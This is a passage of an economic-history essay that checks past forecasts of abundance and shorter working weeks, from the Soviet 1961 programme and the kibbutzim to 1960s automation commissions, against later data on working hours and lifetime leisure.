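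The Soviet Communist Party set dates for the change, which makes its forecast easier to check than most. The programme it adopted in October 1961 promised that by 1970 Soviet output per head would pass the American level and people would work a 35-hour week. By 1980 the country would have the material basis of communism, with real income per head more than three and a half times its starting level, and free housing, public transport and midday meals. It could then come close to distributing goods according to need.

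The Party failed on nearly every count. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output per head grew by about 60 percent between 1960 and 1980 but was about 35 percent of the American level in both years. The 1977 constitution still allowed a 41-hour week. Rents and fares stayed very low but were not abolished. In June 1962, less than eight months after the Party adopted the programme, the government raised the prices of meat and butter. When workers in Novocherkassk protested, troops shot dead more than twenty people.

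The programme of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU) included a list of moral rules, *The Moral Code of the Builder of Communism* (1961). It asked citizens for conscientious work, care for public property and a high sense of public duty, and declared, in Deborah Field's translation, that "man is to man a friend, comrade, and brother". The rule about work ends with the warning that "he who does not work, neither shall he eat". This warning fits Marx's first phase, in which pay depends on labour, but it is odd given the expectation that people would come to want work for its own sake within twenty years. The booklet *Soviet People are building a new society* (1961) said that incomes still depended on the quantity and quality of each person's work.

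In practice, the Soviet state used all of Bellamy's tools and kept money too. Factories hung portraits of their best workers on boards of honour, and the government gave medals to the most productive, and both also paid higher wages for skill and output. In May 1961 the Russian republic, the largest part of the union, passed a decree that let courts banish able-bodied adults for two to five years if they avoided "socially useful" work. A Leningrad court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky to five years' banishment under the decree in 1964.

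In its new programme of 1986, the CPSU listed "moulding the new man" among the successes of the previous twenty-five years. It said that the country had reached "developed socialism" and did not mention the earlier goal of communism by 1980. But Soviet emigrants questioned by economists in the 1970s had described a large trade in private and often illegal work and goods alongside the official economy.

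That trade is poor evidence against Marx or Bellamy, because both would have expected it in a country where people queued for meat. Soviet citizens never had the plenty that was supposed to change them, and they had little say over the industries they were said to own. The record does count against the weaker hope that a state can teach people to stop caring about money while goods are still scarce. It doesn't show what the same people would have wanted if the promises of 1961 had come true.

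### Equal sharing on the kibbutz

The Israeli kibbutz comes much closer to what Wilde and Kropotkin had in mind, because people joined freely and could leave. The first dates from 1910, and by the 1980s there were about 270, with well over 100,000 residents. For most of that time, a kibbutz gave its factory manager and the person who washed the dishes the same standard of living. The community owned the houses, the land and the businesses, and members who left took almost nothing with them.

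Ran Abramitzky, an economist at Stanford University, has studied what sustained equal sharing on the kibbutzim and what weakened it, most fully in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018). Critics since Godwin's day had predicted that equal shares would make everyone idle, but members worked long hours. Abramitzky attributes this partly to the founders' idealism and partly to the fact that people who live, eat and work together soon know who is slacking. Godwin had expected disapproval of idleness to keep people working, and in communities of a few hundred people it seems to have done so reasonably well.

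Abramitzky's *The Effect of Redistribution on Migration* (2009) followed individuals from the Israeli census of 1983 to that of 1995 and compared people who moved into or out of a kibbutz with those who stayed where they were. Members with more education and skill were more likely to leave. People who moved in had tended to earn less than similar workers before they came. Both groups moved to where their work paid better, even though many of the leavers had grown up with equal sharing.

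Suppose five members of a kibbutz produce 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, and share the total equally, so each gets 100. The most productive member could earn 140 outside, and leaves. The others now get 90 each, so the member who produces 120 gives up 30 by staying, up from 20, and may be the next to go. But if the kibbutz also owns a factory that brings in 50 for each member, and leavers lose their claim to it, everyone gets 150 and nobody earns more by leaving. So common wealth can hold an equal community together even if all its members care about money as much as anyone else.

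Then the kibbutzim lost much of their wealth. Many had borrowed heavily, and when the government brought down very high inflation in 1985, real interest rates shot up and left them with debts they could not pay. Living standards fell and more members left. From the 1990s on, kibbutzim increasingly paid members partly according to the market value of their work, while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. By about 2010, roughly three-quarters had made this change.

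The crisis hit some kibbutzim harder than others, so Abramitzky could compare them. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), he found that the richer ones kept more of their equal sharing and the poorer ones moved further towards unequal pay. This fits the utopian writers' prediction that plenty would make it easier to live by other rules. But as the example of the five members shows, the same pattern can arise without any change in motives, because members of a rich kibbutz had more to lose by leaving. Abramitzky's own explanation relies heavily on what members would lose by leaving, though he thinks ideology also played a part.

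Abramitzky and the economist Victor Lavy (2014) compared high-school students in kibbutzim that introduced unequal pay early with students in those that did so later. Students did better at school where the change came early and education would now raise a member's income, and the gain was larger among those whose parents had less education. The community had raised these students under equal sharing, yet the prospect of pay still changed how much they studied. This counts against the view of Bellamy's preacher that new surroundings would be enough to kill the desire for gain.

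The kibbutz was not a test of abundance, though. Even the richest kibbutzim needed their members to work full weeks, and all of them were in a country that paid people by skill. If machines did most of the work, the ablest members might have no better-paid job to leave for, and the incentive to leave that Abramitzky measured would be much weaker. The kibbutz was never rich or isolated enough to show whether people would then share contentedly or compete for rank as they do in Bellamy's Boston.

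## What did the automation forecasters and commissions predict?

Bellamy and Keynes tried to imagine how abundance would change people's characters. The American engineers and economists who took up the subject after 1930 mostly asked the narrower question of how few hours of work machines would leave. Claims about values came back mainly in the 1960s, when computers made such short working hours seem close.

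### The sixteen-hour week

Technocracy was an American movement that was briefly famous in the winter of 1932–33, when about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. Its leaders wanted engineers to run the economy and energy certificates to replace money. They promised every family in North America $20,000 a year for a sixteen-hour week. An equal share of the whole output of 1929, a boom year, would have given an American family of four about $3,400. To get nearly six times as much in a third of the hours, people would have had to produce about seventeen times as much per hour.

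Stuart Chase called this "perhaps the peak of promises" in *The Economy of Abundance*, which lists it with other estimates that The Roots of Progress reprints. Charles Steinmetz, an electrical engineer who died in 1923, had predicted a two-hour day, but with a family budget that covered only "necessities and comforts". Walter Polakov thought four six-hour days a week would be enough, with two weeks' holiday. Harold Rugg estimated a week of sixteen to twenty hours, with minimum living standards ten to twenty times those of 1929. Fred Henderson believed existing machines and knowledge could multiply production tenfold if people had the money to buy the goods, and he expected a working year of six months, like a university don's.

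Only Steinmetz and the technocrats predicted what would happen, and the technocrats' promise depended on the country putting them in charge. Polakov, Rugg, Henderson and Buckminster Fuller, with his figure of four million workers, estimated what industry could do.

Their estimates can be checked roughly. Many of these writers blamed waste and bad organisation, so if they were right, the factories of 1934 could have produced most of what they described. Chase thought a presidential "Industrial General Staff" could double living standards, and the economist J. A. Hobson thought the world could at least double its output per head. American output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, when the government directed much of industry towards the war. But by then millions of unemployed people had gone back to work, and those with jobs were working longer hours. This gives some support to Chase and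 Hobson, but none to the prediction of a tenfold rise in output with a short working week.

### The four-day week of the 1950s

In 1955, the congressional Subcommittee on Economic Stabilization held nine days of hearings on automation, a word not yet in standard dictionaries. None of the witnesses, from unions or management, opposed automation. In *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the subcommittee concluded that the country was entering an industrial age "the significance of which we cannot predict", and that only a small though conspicuous share of workers would be directly involved.

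In 1956, an election year, Nixon forecast a four-day week. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, sent a telegram asking the administration to outline the laws that would bring it about. According to Naked Capitalism, Nixon replied that "mere artificial legislation" could not do it, and President Eisenhower said that more leisure would be wonderful but that nobody could make it happen by saying so. Reuther had identified a weakness in the forecast, because higher productivity does not shorten the working week until employers, unions or lawmakers agree to shorten it.

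According to a history of the debate in The American Interest, though, Reuther was unenthusiastic about the union movement's campaign for a thirty-hour week because he thought Americans were not ready to use leisure "intelligently". The sociologist David Riesman had the same worry, and proposed a federal Office of Recreation to help people cope with their coming free time.

### The Triple Revolution

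Donald Michael coined the word "cybernation" in *Cybernation* (1962), a report for a research centre in Santa Barbara, California, to avoid repeating "automation and computers". He expected that within two decades machines would do original thinking as well as most middle-level employees, and he warned that this would challenge society's basic values. But his stated assumptions for those two decades included "no major shifts in underlying social attitudes" or in public and private goals, so he was considering how machines would affect people whose wants stayed the same.

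In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), which shared the centre's post-office box, sent President Lyndon Johnson a much bolder memorandum. It eventually had thirty-five signatories, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Theobald and Michael Harrington, whose book on American poverty was then well known. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and cybernation. The committee wrote mostly about cybernation, which it said gave "almost unlimited productive capacity" while needing ever less labour.

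The committee argued that distributing income only through jobs was holding output far below what machines could supply. It reasoned that most Americans could buy things only because someone in their family had a job. When machines replaced that worker, the family fell back on small benefits and bought little, so firms produced less and other workers lost their jobs. The committee asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right".

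As evidence, the committee cited output per hour, which had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average. It expected this growth to speed up further. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent in the 1960s, but the committee thought that about eight million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count. It also estimated that private industry had created, on its own, only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

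The committee predicted less about what people would come to want than its reputation suggests. It called the right to an income only a first step in "the reconstruction of the value system". It believed that activities people thought of as non-economic, above all teaching and learning, would absorb many of the people industry no longer needed. But it added that it was "not able to predict the long-run patterns of human activity" in a country that needed fewer workers, and that society must encourage the new activities. Most of this is exhortation, and the committee's actual forecast was about jobs.

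That forecast failed quickly. Unemployment had fallen to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, and it reached 3.4 percent later in the decade. The fast growth in productivity was also weaker evidence than it looked, because output per hour usually jumps when an economy recovers from a recession and firms put idle plant back to use. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor at the time, later recalled that the government's labour statisticians had found no sign of a wholesale loss of jobs in their productivity figures, and that they had turned out to know more than "the alarmists".

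### The official answer

Congress set up a commission on the question in August 1964. Its fourteen members included Reuther and two other union leaders, the heads of IBM and Polaroid, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Robert Solow. Much later, Solow criticized Keynes for ignoring who owned the machines. Congress asked the commission to look only ten years ahead.

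In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress disagreed with the "extreme view" that the country was close to a glut of productivity that would make paid employment obsolete. It also disagreed with the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems.

Output per hour in the private economy rose by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the difference came from farming; outside farming, the growth rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 percent. At 3 percent a year, output per hour doubles in about 24 years, which the Commission thought was enough to explain why people felt that everything was changing. But it found no sharp break with the past and expected none in the next decade.

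The Commission was confident partly because inventions take a long time to affect the economy. Its studies suggested that a major discovery might take fourteen years to reach its first commercial use, and perhaps five more to have a large economic effect. Anything that would transform the economy by 1976 should therefore already have been visible in 1966. This reasoning is sensible for a ten-year forecast but gives almost no help with a forty-year one.

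The Commission then asked why unemployment had been high. If output per hour grows by 3 percent a year, the workforce grows by 1.5 percent, and the average worker's hours fall by half a percent, output must grow by about 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by only 2.4 percent a year, and the Commission calculated that another 0.4 points would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 growth averaged more than 4.5 percent, and unemployment fell even though machines kept improving.

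This is what the Commission meant by its best-known sentence, that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". A new machine can eliminate a particular typist's or miner's job, but whether the economy has another one for them depends on how much people and governments are spending. If unemployment crept up, the Commission wrote, public policy would be at fault. The claim assumes there will always be something worth paying people to do. That was a safe assumption for 1966 to 1976, but the Commission did not try to show that it would always hold.

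The Commission also had a projection from government statisticians that 88.7 million people would be employed in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. Actual employment that year, during a deep recession, was about 86 million. The statisticians had assumed 3 percent unemployment and the actual rate was about 8.5 percent, so they were nearly right about the number of jobs but wrong about how well the government would manage demand.

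Although the Commission did not believe that work was ending, it proposed some of the same things as the Triple Revolution committee. It too wanted a guaranteed floor under family incomes, though for people who could not or should not work, and it wanted the government to act as an "employer of last resort" for people who had trouble finding jobs.

Johnson had specifically asked the members how long people should work per day, week, year and lifetime. After many hours of research and debate, they reported "our inability to reach agreement" on any meaningful recommendation. They did write that Americans would "no doubt" go on taking part of their rising productivity as leisure, through longer holidays, earlier retirement, sabbaticals or shorter hours. They didn't predict how much, but they noted that average annual hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. At that rate, a forty-hour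 week in 1965 would have fallen to 35 or 36 hours by 2000.

The most important official inquiry of the period rejected the idea that machines were about to end employment, for reasons that held up over the decade it was asked about, and it did not forecast a society of leisure.

### Where the 22-hour week came from

The Commission published its experts' studies in separate volumes, warning that "we endorse the findings of none". One was *The Leisure Component of Economic Growth*, by Juanita Kreps and Joseph Spengler, both economists at Duke University. The three figures for 1985 that Kreps gave the Senate a year later, including the 22-hour week, almost certainly grew out of this work. They were therefore two professors' calculation rather than an official prediction, although some retellings credit them to a government commission or to the Senate.

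The 22-hour week was a conditional projection, as Kreps made clear to the senators, and the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. If output per person could grow by about 3 percent a year, it would be 1.8 times as high after twenty years, so people could produce the 1965 amount in 40 ÷ 1.8 hours, or about 22. Growth was slower, and the same calculation with the actual figures for 1965 to 1985 gives about 26 hours.

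The three figures were alternatives, each using up the whole gain, so nobody could have had the 22-hour week and also retired at 38. Kreps put them side by side because she was interested in how people should spread their free time over a lifetime. Her *Lifetime Allocation of Work and Leisure* (1968) compared the United States with countries including Britain, West Germany and Sweden, and found that Americans were increasingly retiring before 65 while Europeans were not. She suggested that workers and the economy might do better if people took more of their leisure during their working lives, as longer holidays, retraining or shorter weeks.

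### What the newspapers and magazines foresaw

The North Carolina newspaper article of November 1967 took its figures from the political scientist Sebastian de Grazia. In the text Gizmodo reprints, de Grazia forecast an average work week of 31 hours by 2000, and perhaps as few as 21. By 2020 it might be 26 hours, or even 16. Gizmodo's headline gives only the 16, the bottom of his range for 2020.

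Even to reach the top of the range, 31 hours by 2000, the working week would have had to shrink from 40 hours about twice as fast as the Commission's trend. To reach 21 hours, it would have had to shrink about five times as fast. De Grazia's own book, *Of Time, Work, and Leisure* (1962), argued that Americans had gained much less free time since the nineteenth century than the official hours suggested.

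He expected the leisure society to be unhappy because people would not have chosen their free time. Machines would take the jobs that needed little intelligence, and any such jobs that remained would carry "the stigma of stupidity". People would rather not work than take them, and those who did would become "a politically inferior class". One remedy raised in the article was a guaranteed annual wage for people who thought they had the temperament for a life of leisure.

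*The Futurists*, a 1966 essay in Time, predicted that machines would make everyone in the United States "independently wealthy" by 2000. It cited an unattributed estimate that only a tenth of the population would work, compared with 40 percent at the time, and that the rest would have to be paid to be idle. Families without work would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars, four or five times the median family income of the day. But the magazine reported that most of the futurists thought work would still be the only way to gain responsibility and power.

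De Grazia and these futurists agreed that few people would need a job, but disagreed about whether people would still want one. The futurists' view implies that the remaining jobs would be a positional good, and that people would compete fiercely for them however comfortable they were at home. De Grazia's implies that most people would avoid those jobs, so there would be little competition for them. Neither gave any evidence about how people treat work when they do not need the pay.

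*Time* also printed a forecast about manners. John Fisher of Tempo, General Electric's think tank, thought that by 1984 people would study for 25 years, work for 25 and spend the last 25 enjoying the results. He expected that there would not be enough work to go round, and that holding a second job would therefore become "as socially unacceptable as bigamy". Americans had developed no such taboo by 1984, but work had not become scarce in the way Fisher assumed it would.

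### Kahn and Wiener on the erosion of striving

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener made the period's most careful forecast about motives in an essay for *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the journal *Daedalus* devoted to a commission on the future that Bell chaired. They listed thirteen long-term trends, including growth in wealth, city life and education and a more worldly culture, and asked what the world would look like if these continued for 33 years without interruption. They called this projection "surprise-free", but remarked that 33 years without surprises would be very surprising.

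On those terms, Kahn and Wiener thought a "postindustrial society" was likely to develop in the rich parts of the world. Most people there would work in services, incomes would have a floor, and efficiency would no longer be a primary concern. "Work-oriented, achievement-oriented, advancement-oriented values" would "erode", along with values tied to the national interest, and "sensate, secular, humanistic, perhaps self-indulgent, criteria" would become central. "Sensate" was the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's word for a worldly, empirical culture, and they noted that it did not mean sensual.

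They did not say how far these values would erode, or among whom, so surveys of what people value can test only the direction of the change. Their forecast also assumed there would be no wars, civil strife, depression, economic stagnation, new mass movements or upsetting effects of new ideas. Almost any 33-year period includes at least one of these, which a defender could use to excuse a failed forecast.

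Kahn and Wiener put the income needed for the postindustrial stage at something over $4,000 of output per head, in 1965 dollars, when the United States was already at $3,560. They added that the figure would be higher for countries with a strong tradition of economic striving, such as West Germany, or with high expectations of affluence, such as the United States. This makes the condition partly circular, because the income at which striving fades would depend on how much a country strives. Keynes's idea of absolute needs has the same problem. American output per head reached about $8,000 in 1965 dollars by 2000, within Kahn and Wiener's range of under $5,000 to over $15,000, though they had expected a figure nearer the top.

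One of their thirteen trends is also in tension with their conclusion. It is a long movement towards "bourgeois" elites, meaning people who value personal achievement, financial prudence and success at work as a moral duty. They thought that industrial societies, even communist ones, might need such values. If all the trends continued, the elites would become more devoted to achievement while the society around them cared about it less. That is possible, and some contemporaries thought they already saw it among students, but Kahn and Wiener did not explain how it would work.

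They gave more detail in their book *The Year 2000*. According to The American Interest, their main scenario had lower-middle-class Americans working two-thirds as many hours in 2000 as in 1965 and earning between $82,000 and $164,000 a year in recent dollars. They described nine versions of a four-day week, none longer than thirty hours. They worried that people with more leisure would turn to vulgar pastimes and jingoism, but expected that "70 or 80 percent of people" would become gentlemen who put great effort into sport, chess, music, languages or philosophy. *Time* had credited Kahn with foreseeing a whole society of "wholesome degeneracy", but in the *Daedalus* essay the phrase describes only the barbecue culture of coastal California.

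### People who doubted it at the time

Some of the doubters were among the forecasters themselves. Bell opened the Daedalus issue by writing that there were no reliable methods of prediction, even for technology, and that the United States of 2000 would be more like that of 1967 than different from it. The economist Martin Shubik told the group that talk of "worlds of abundance" was nonsense. Even if the country spent a million dollars per person on health, education and welfare, he said, somebody would still have to decide who got what. His example was very costly care for a ninety-year-old. Higher output does not remove the need for such decisions, because doctors can always find another expensive thing to do for a patient.

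Ross Wilhelm, who taught business at the University of Michigan, disputed the forecast on other grounds in a June 1969 radio talk, *Leisure time crisis*. He argued that people who feared a crisis of empty time overestimated how far working hours would fall and failed to see that leisure was limited by money. Americans had about as much free time in 1969 as in 1950, he said, but far more of them owned boats, camping gear or a summer home because their incomes had risen.

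Wilhelm then argued that the crisis could never arrive. If productivity rose enough to halve the working week, he said, incomes would probably be at least twice as high, and people with twice the money would have no trouble filling their time. The arithmetic doesn't work as stated, because doubling productivity could halve the week or double incomes, but doing both would require quadrupling it. Wilhelm was assuming that people would keep splitting their gains between money and time, in which case a halved week would be very far off.

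Wilhelm's observation about boats and summer homes holds up better than his arithmetic, and it counts against the expectation that free time will replace the desire for money. The people he described wanted more of the kind of leisure that costs money, so they had a reason to keep working.

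## Did richer societies take their gains as leisure?

Richer societies have taken part of their gains as leisure, but a smaller part than most forecasters expected. Much of that leisure has come in old age, whereas the forecasters mostly predicted a shorter working week.

### The working year since 1870

In the late nineteenth century, the average worker in today's wealthy countries worked between 2,700 and 3,500 hours a year, according to Our World in Data (2024). The recent range is 1,300 to 1,800 hours. The two ranges are not fully comparable, because the figures up to 1938 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 cover all employees and the self-employed (Our World in Data, *Annual working hours per worker*, 2025).

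The table gives annual hours per worker. The figures come from Huberman and Minns's *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (2005), which follows fourteen countries from 1870 to 2000, except in the columns marked OECD. Those cover later years, and their figures appear in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), from the Japanese labour institute JILPT, and in Voronoi's *Visualizing Annual Working Hours in OECD Countries*.

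| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 | 2000 (OECD) | 2016 (OECD) | 2021 (OECD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 | 1,880 | 1,822 | 1,791 |
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 | 1,526 | 1,541 | 1,497 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 | 1,465 | 1,396 | 1,349 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 | 1,542 | 1,507 | 1,490 |
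| Italy | 3,000 | 2,953 | 2,153 | 1,951 | 1,825 | 1,612 | 1,828 | 1,692 | 1,669 |

The two estimates for Italy in 2000 differ by more than 200 hours, so it is safer to compare years within one source than across both. The OECD also warns that its figures are better suited to comparisons over time than between countries.

British working hours fell by less than 4 percent between 1870 and 1913, and then by 15 percent in the next sixteen years. Across Europe, unions and newly enfranchised workers were pressing governments for shorter hours, and the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, promoted the eight-hour day. Keynes published his essay in 1930, just after the steepest peacetime fall on record. If British hours had kept falling at the 1913 to 1929 rate for another hundred years, they would have reached about 820 a year, close to the 780 of a fifteen-hour week. Nothing in his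 essay suggests that he worked it out this way, but the trend makes his prediction look less eccentric for its time.

Starting the comparison in the late nineteenth century may also exaggerate the long-run fall in working hours. The economic historian Robert Whaples cites an estimate that settlers in the seventeenth-century Chesapeake did eight to ten hours of hard labour a day for at least half the year, plus about three hours of other tasks, while English labourers probably averaged about six hours of heavy labour. Estimates for this period are very imprecise, but if these are roughly right, some of the fall since 1870 only reversed an earlier rise.

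Annual working hours in America fell by about a third between 1870 and 1950, but by only 6 percent in the following fifty years. Between 1980 and 2000 they rose slightly, from 1,853 to 1,878. Over the same period German and French hours fell by about 14 percent and British hours by 6 percent. Since 2000 the decline has slowed in Europe too. Between 2000 and 2016 American hours fell by 3 percent and French hours by just over 2 percent, while British hours rose a little. The gap between America and western Europe opened mostly in the last quarter of the twentieth century and has changed little since.

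Even Germany, which has the shortest working year in the table, is more than 70 percent above 780 hours. De Grazia expected an American working week of at most 31 hours by 2000, but in Friedman's series it was still about 39. Kahn and Wiener's main scenario implied roughly 1,330 hours a year for lower-middle-class Americans in 2000, but Americans that year worked over 500 hours more. The average German now works close to 1,330 hours, partly because so many Germans work part-time.

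The most accurate forecasters expected people to keep dividing their gains between money and time much as before. In an illustration that put a third of growth into leisure, Kreps arrived at a 37½-hour week in 1980, and the actual week was about 38½ hours. The National Commission noted that hours were falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. American annual hours fell about 0.2 percent a year from 1960 to 2000.

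### Why Europeans work less than Americans

In 2000 Germans had about 42 days of vacation and public holidays and Americans had 20. Huberman and Minns calculate that this explains 45 percent of the difference in annual working hours between the two countries. Germans already had more days off in 1900, with 18 compared with 5 for Americans. For most of the period, Europeans made up for their extra days off with longer weeks, so they worked at least as many hours in total as Americans. European weeks then shortened faster than American ones, and by the 1980s Europeans were working both shorter weeks and fewer days a year.

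Economists have offered several explanations for why Americans work more than Europeans. Edward Prescott blamed high European taxes, which reduce the reward for an extra hour of work. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman pointed to unequal American pay, because people who work longer move up the pay scale, and moving up is worth more where pay is more unequal. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote attributed most of the gap to European unions and labour laws.

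All three explanations are about the late twentieth century, and Huberman and Minns object that the pattern is older than any of these causes. After adjusting for income, they find that Americans, Canadians and Australians already tended to work longer than Europeans around 1900, before high taxes and welfare states. They attribute this to sparse settlement, which let workers live closer to their jobs and travel faster. Getting to work took less time, so they worked more days. But this explanation rests on only three countries outside Europe, which also differ from Europe in many other ways, so it would be hard to tell from these data whether short commutes made the difference.

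None of these explanations depends on Americans caring more about money than Germans do. If they are right, the same person would work longer hours in the United States than in Germany.

### Counting free time over a whole life

Crafts calculates that British men's free time grew by 20 percent between 1931 and 2011, whereas Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week implied growth of 52 percent in a hundred years. He counts all waking hours outside paid work as free time and allows eight hours a night for sleep, which leaves 112 waking hours a week. In 1931 men worked 2,500 hours a year, or 48.1 a week, which left 63.9 hours free. In 2011 they worked 1,840 hours a year, which left 76.6 hours a week. A fifteen-hour week would have left 97.

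But this covers only men who are still working, so Crafts repeats the calculation for a whole adult life. For each age from fifty upwards, he works out the chance that a man of twenty survives to that age, is still working and then stops. He uses these chances to average the years left to live, which gives an expected retirement of 4.66 years for 1931. At the death rates of the time, a man of twenty could expect to live another 47.1 years, so he could expect to work for 42.4 of them. At 2,500 hours a year, that is 106,100 hours of paid work. A year has 5,844 waking hours, so subtracting paid work from the waking hours in 47.1 years leaves 169,152 hours for leisure and housework together.

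By 2011 a man of twenty could expect to live another 59.4 years, working for 43 of them at 1,840 hours a year and spending 16.37 in retirement. That left him 267,959 hours for everything else, 58 percent more than a man of twenty had in 1931. Almost all of the twelve extra years of life went into retirement, and he could expect to work for slightly more years than the man in 1931. About 69 percent of the extra hours came after he stopped work, and much of the rest came from holidays, which grew from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8.

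These estimates assume that death and retirement rates stay as they were when the man was twenty. But men who were twenty in 1931 lived longer than that year's rates implied. Using the rates they went on to experience, Crafts puts their expected retirement at 9.84 years, and the gain by 2011 shrinks from nearly twelve years to eight.

Crafts had to guess what Keynes would have assumed about old age. He uses the life expectancy that demographers of the 1930s thought would be the limit, and assumes that every man works 780 hours a year and retires by 65. This gives a lifetime total of 258,720 hours outside paid work, 53 percent more than in 1931. The actual increase was 58 percent, so Crafts concludes that it exceeded anything Keynes might have predicted.

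This depends heavily on the short lifespans Crafts assumes for Keynes's forecast. With the lifespans and retirement ages of 2011, a fifteen-hour week would give a man about 314,000 hours of free time, 85 percent more than in 1931. The actual increase is well short of that. Keynes's forecast was about what men would do with higher income, but they gained most of their extra free time by living longer. Crafts attributes 8.8 of the 11.7 years added to expected retirement to lower death rates.

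Free time also includes housework, and men do more of it than they used to. Crafts has time diaries, which are daily records of what people do, only from the 1970s on. So he assumes that in 1931 men before retirement did half as much housework as in 1971, based on American evidence and the fact that only about a tenth of married women had jobs in 1931. On that assumption, lifetime leisure without housework rose by 42 percent. It rose by 37 percent if men in 1931 did a quarter of the 1971 amount, and by 48 percent if they did three-quarters. All three figures are below the 55 to 59 percent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected for leisure alone.

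Longer retirement also helps explain why the working week did not shrink further. A man in 1931 could expect to live 11.4 years after 65, and a man in 2011 could expect 18.3, so the second needs about 1.6 times the savings to live equally well in retirement. A pension tied to final salary makes shorter hours more expensive still. Suppose a man due a pension of two-thirds of his final pay goes half-time at 55 and retires at 65. He loses five years' salary over those ten years, and his pension halves, which loses him a third of a year's salary for every year he is retired. The total loss is 8.8 years' salary if he is retired for 11.4 years, and 11 if he is retired for 18.3. He may therefore give up leisure at 55 to pay for leisure later, without caring about money for its own sake.

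The Skidelskys thought it must be wrong to leave so much leisure until the last years of life, when people may be less able to enjoy it. Crafts replies that Britons between 65 and 85 report higher life satisfaction than people of working age. That is a fair answer to the fear that retirement is miserable, but it doesn't show that people would turn down the chance to take some of that leisure earlier.

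### How much leisure have Americans gained?

The two best-known US studies give conflicting estimates. Ramey and Francis (2009) found that leisure per person grew by only four or five hours a week over the twentieth century. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, found that it grew by about six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women between 1965 and 2003 alone.

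Ramey and Francis started with the 168 hours in a week, subtracted paid work, commuting, school, housework, and 77 hours for sleeping, eating and washing, and counted the rest as leisure. To decide doubtful cases, they relied partly on a 1985 survey in which people rated how much they enjoyed various activities from zero to ten. Sex scored 9.3, work 7, housework 5.8 and laundry 4.8. They mostly excluded from leisure the activities that people enjoyed less than work.

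Between 1900 and 2005, the average paid work of American men aged 25 to 54, employed or not, fell from 49 hours a week to 37, while that of women the same age rose from 8 to 26. Housework fell from 50 hours to 31 for women and rose from 4 to 17 for men. Combined hours of paid work and housework therefore changed little, from about 53 to 54 for men and from about 58 to 57 for women. *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men*, from Economist Writing Every Day, extends the comparison to 2023, when women still worked more in total.

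Younger people worked less but spent most of the time this freed on school. Among those aged 14 to 17, average school time rose from 6 hours a week to 24. People over 65 gained the most leisure, about 14 hours a week. Lifetime leisure after age 14 is almost 50 percent higher for people born in 2000 than for those born in 1890, nearly all of it because they live longer. This is close to Crafts's result for British men.

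Ramey and Francis also explain why the usual account overstates how much working hours fell in the twentieth century. Many writers start from factory hours in 1900, but factories then employed only a fifth of American workers and kept longer hours than most other employers. Ramey and Francis include farm and government workers and estimate that the average week in 1900 was 53 hours, compared with 59 in Huberman and Minns's series.

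In a 2006 draft, Aguiar and Hurst used time diaries from five surveys of Americans aged 21 to 65 who had not retired, adjusting for changes in age, education and family. Men's paid work, including commuting and breaks, fell by almost 12 hours a week, while their housework rose by much less. Women did 11 fewer hours of housework a week and 3 more of paid work. Aguiar and Hurst estimate that the gain in leisure was equivalent to five to ten extra weeks of holiday a year.

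The studies differ partly over child care. Ramey and Francis count feeding and dressing children as housework, and only talking and playing with them as leisure. Aguiar and Hurst count all of it as leisure in their preferred measure, arguing that parents cannot really buy a substitute for raising their own children. Ramey and Francis also take paid hours from a household survey in which people estimate their working time, which usually gives longer hours than diaries do. In the early years, they do not count meals at work as work. They describe their own gains since 1965 as "somewhat smaller", but this understates the difference for people aged 25 to 54, whose leisure falls by about two hours a week between 1960 and 2005 in their table.

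Diaries are probably a better guide to recent decades than rough estimates, because the hours in a diary must add up to 24. But the 2003 survey asked about child care in more detail than earlier ones, and Aguiar and Hurst suspect that this exaggerated the increase in child care time. Their narrowest measure of leisure, which excludes sleep, meals and routine child care, still rises by 6.4 hours a week for men and 3.8 for women. Few diaries exist from before 1965, and Ramey and Francis's figures are uncertain. When they made five extreme assumptions at once, their estimate of leisure in the early twentieth century fell by three hours a week, which would raise the century's gain from about four hours to about seven.

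On either account, leisure grew much less than output. American output per hour in 2005 was more than nine times its 1900 level. By Ramey and Francis's estimate, leisure grew by about 10 percent over the same period, and by only 3 percent after 1930.

### Poor countries, rich countries and a slow decline

If people take some of their gains as leisure, adults in poor countries should work more than adults in rich ones. In *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2018) tested this with household surveys from 80 countries. They focused on 48 countries where the surveys ran all year and covered actual hours in every job, including unpaid work on family farms. Adults, including those who did not work, averaged 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of these countries and 18.9 in the richest third.

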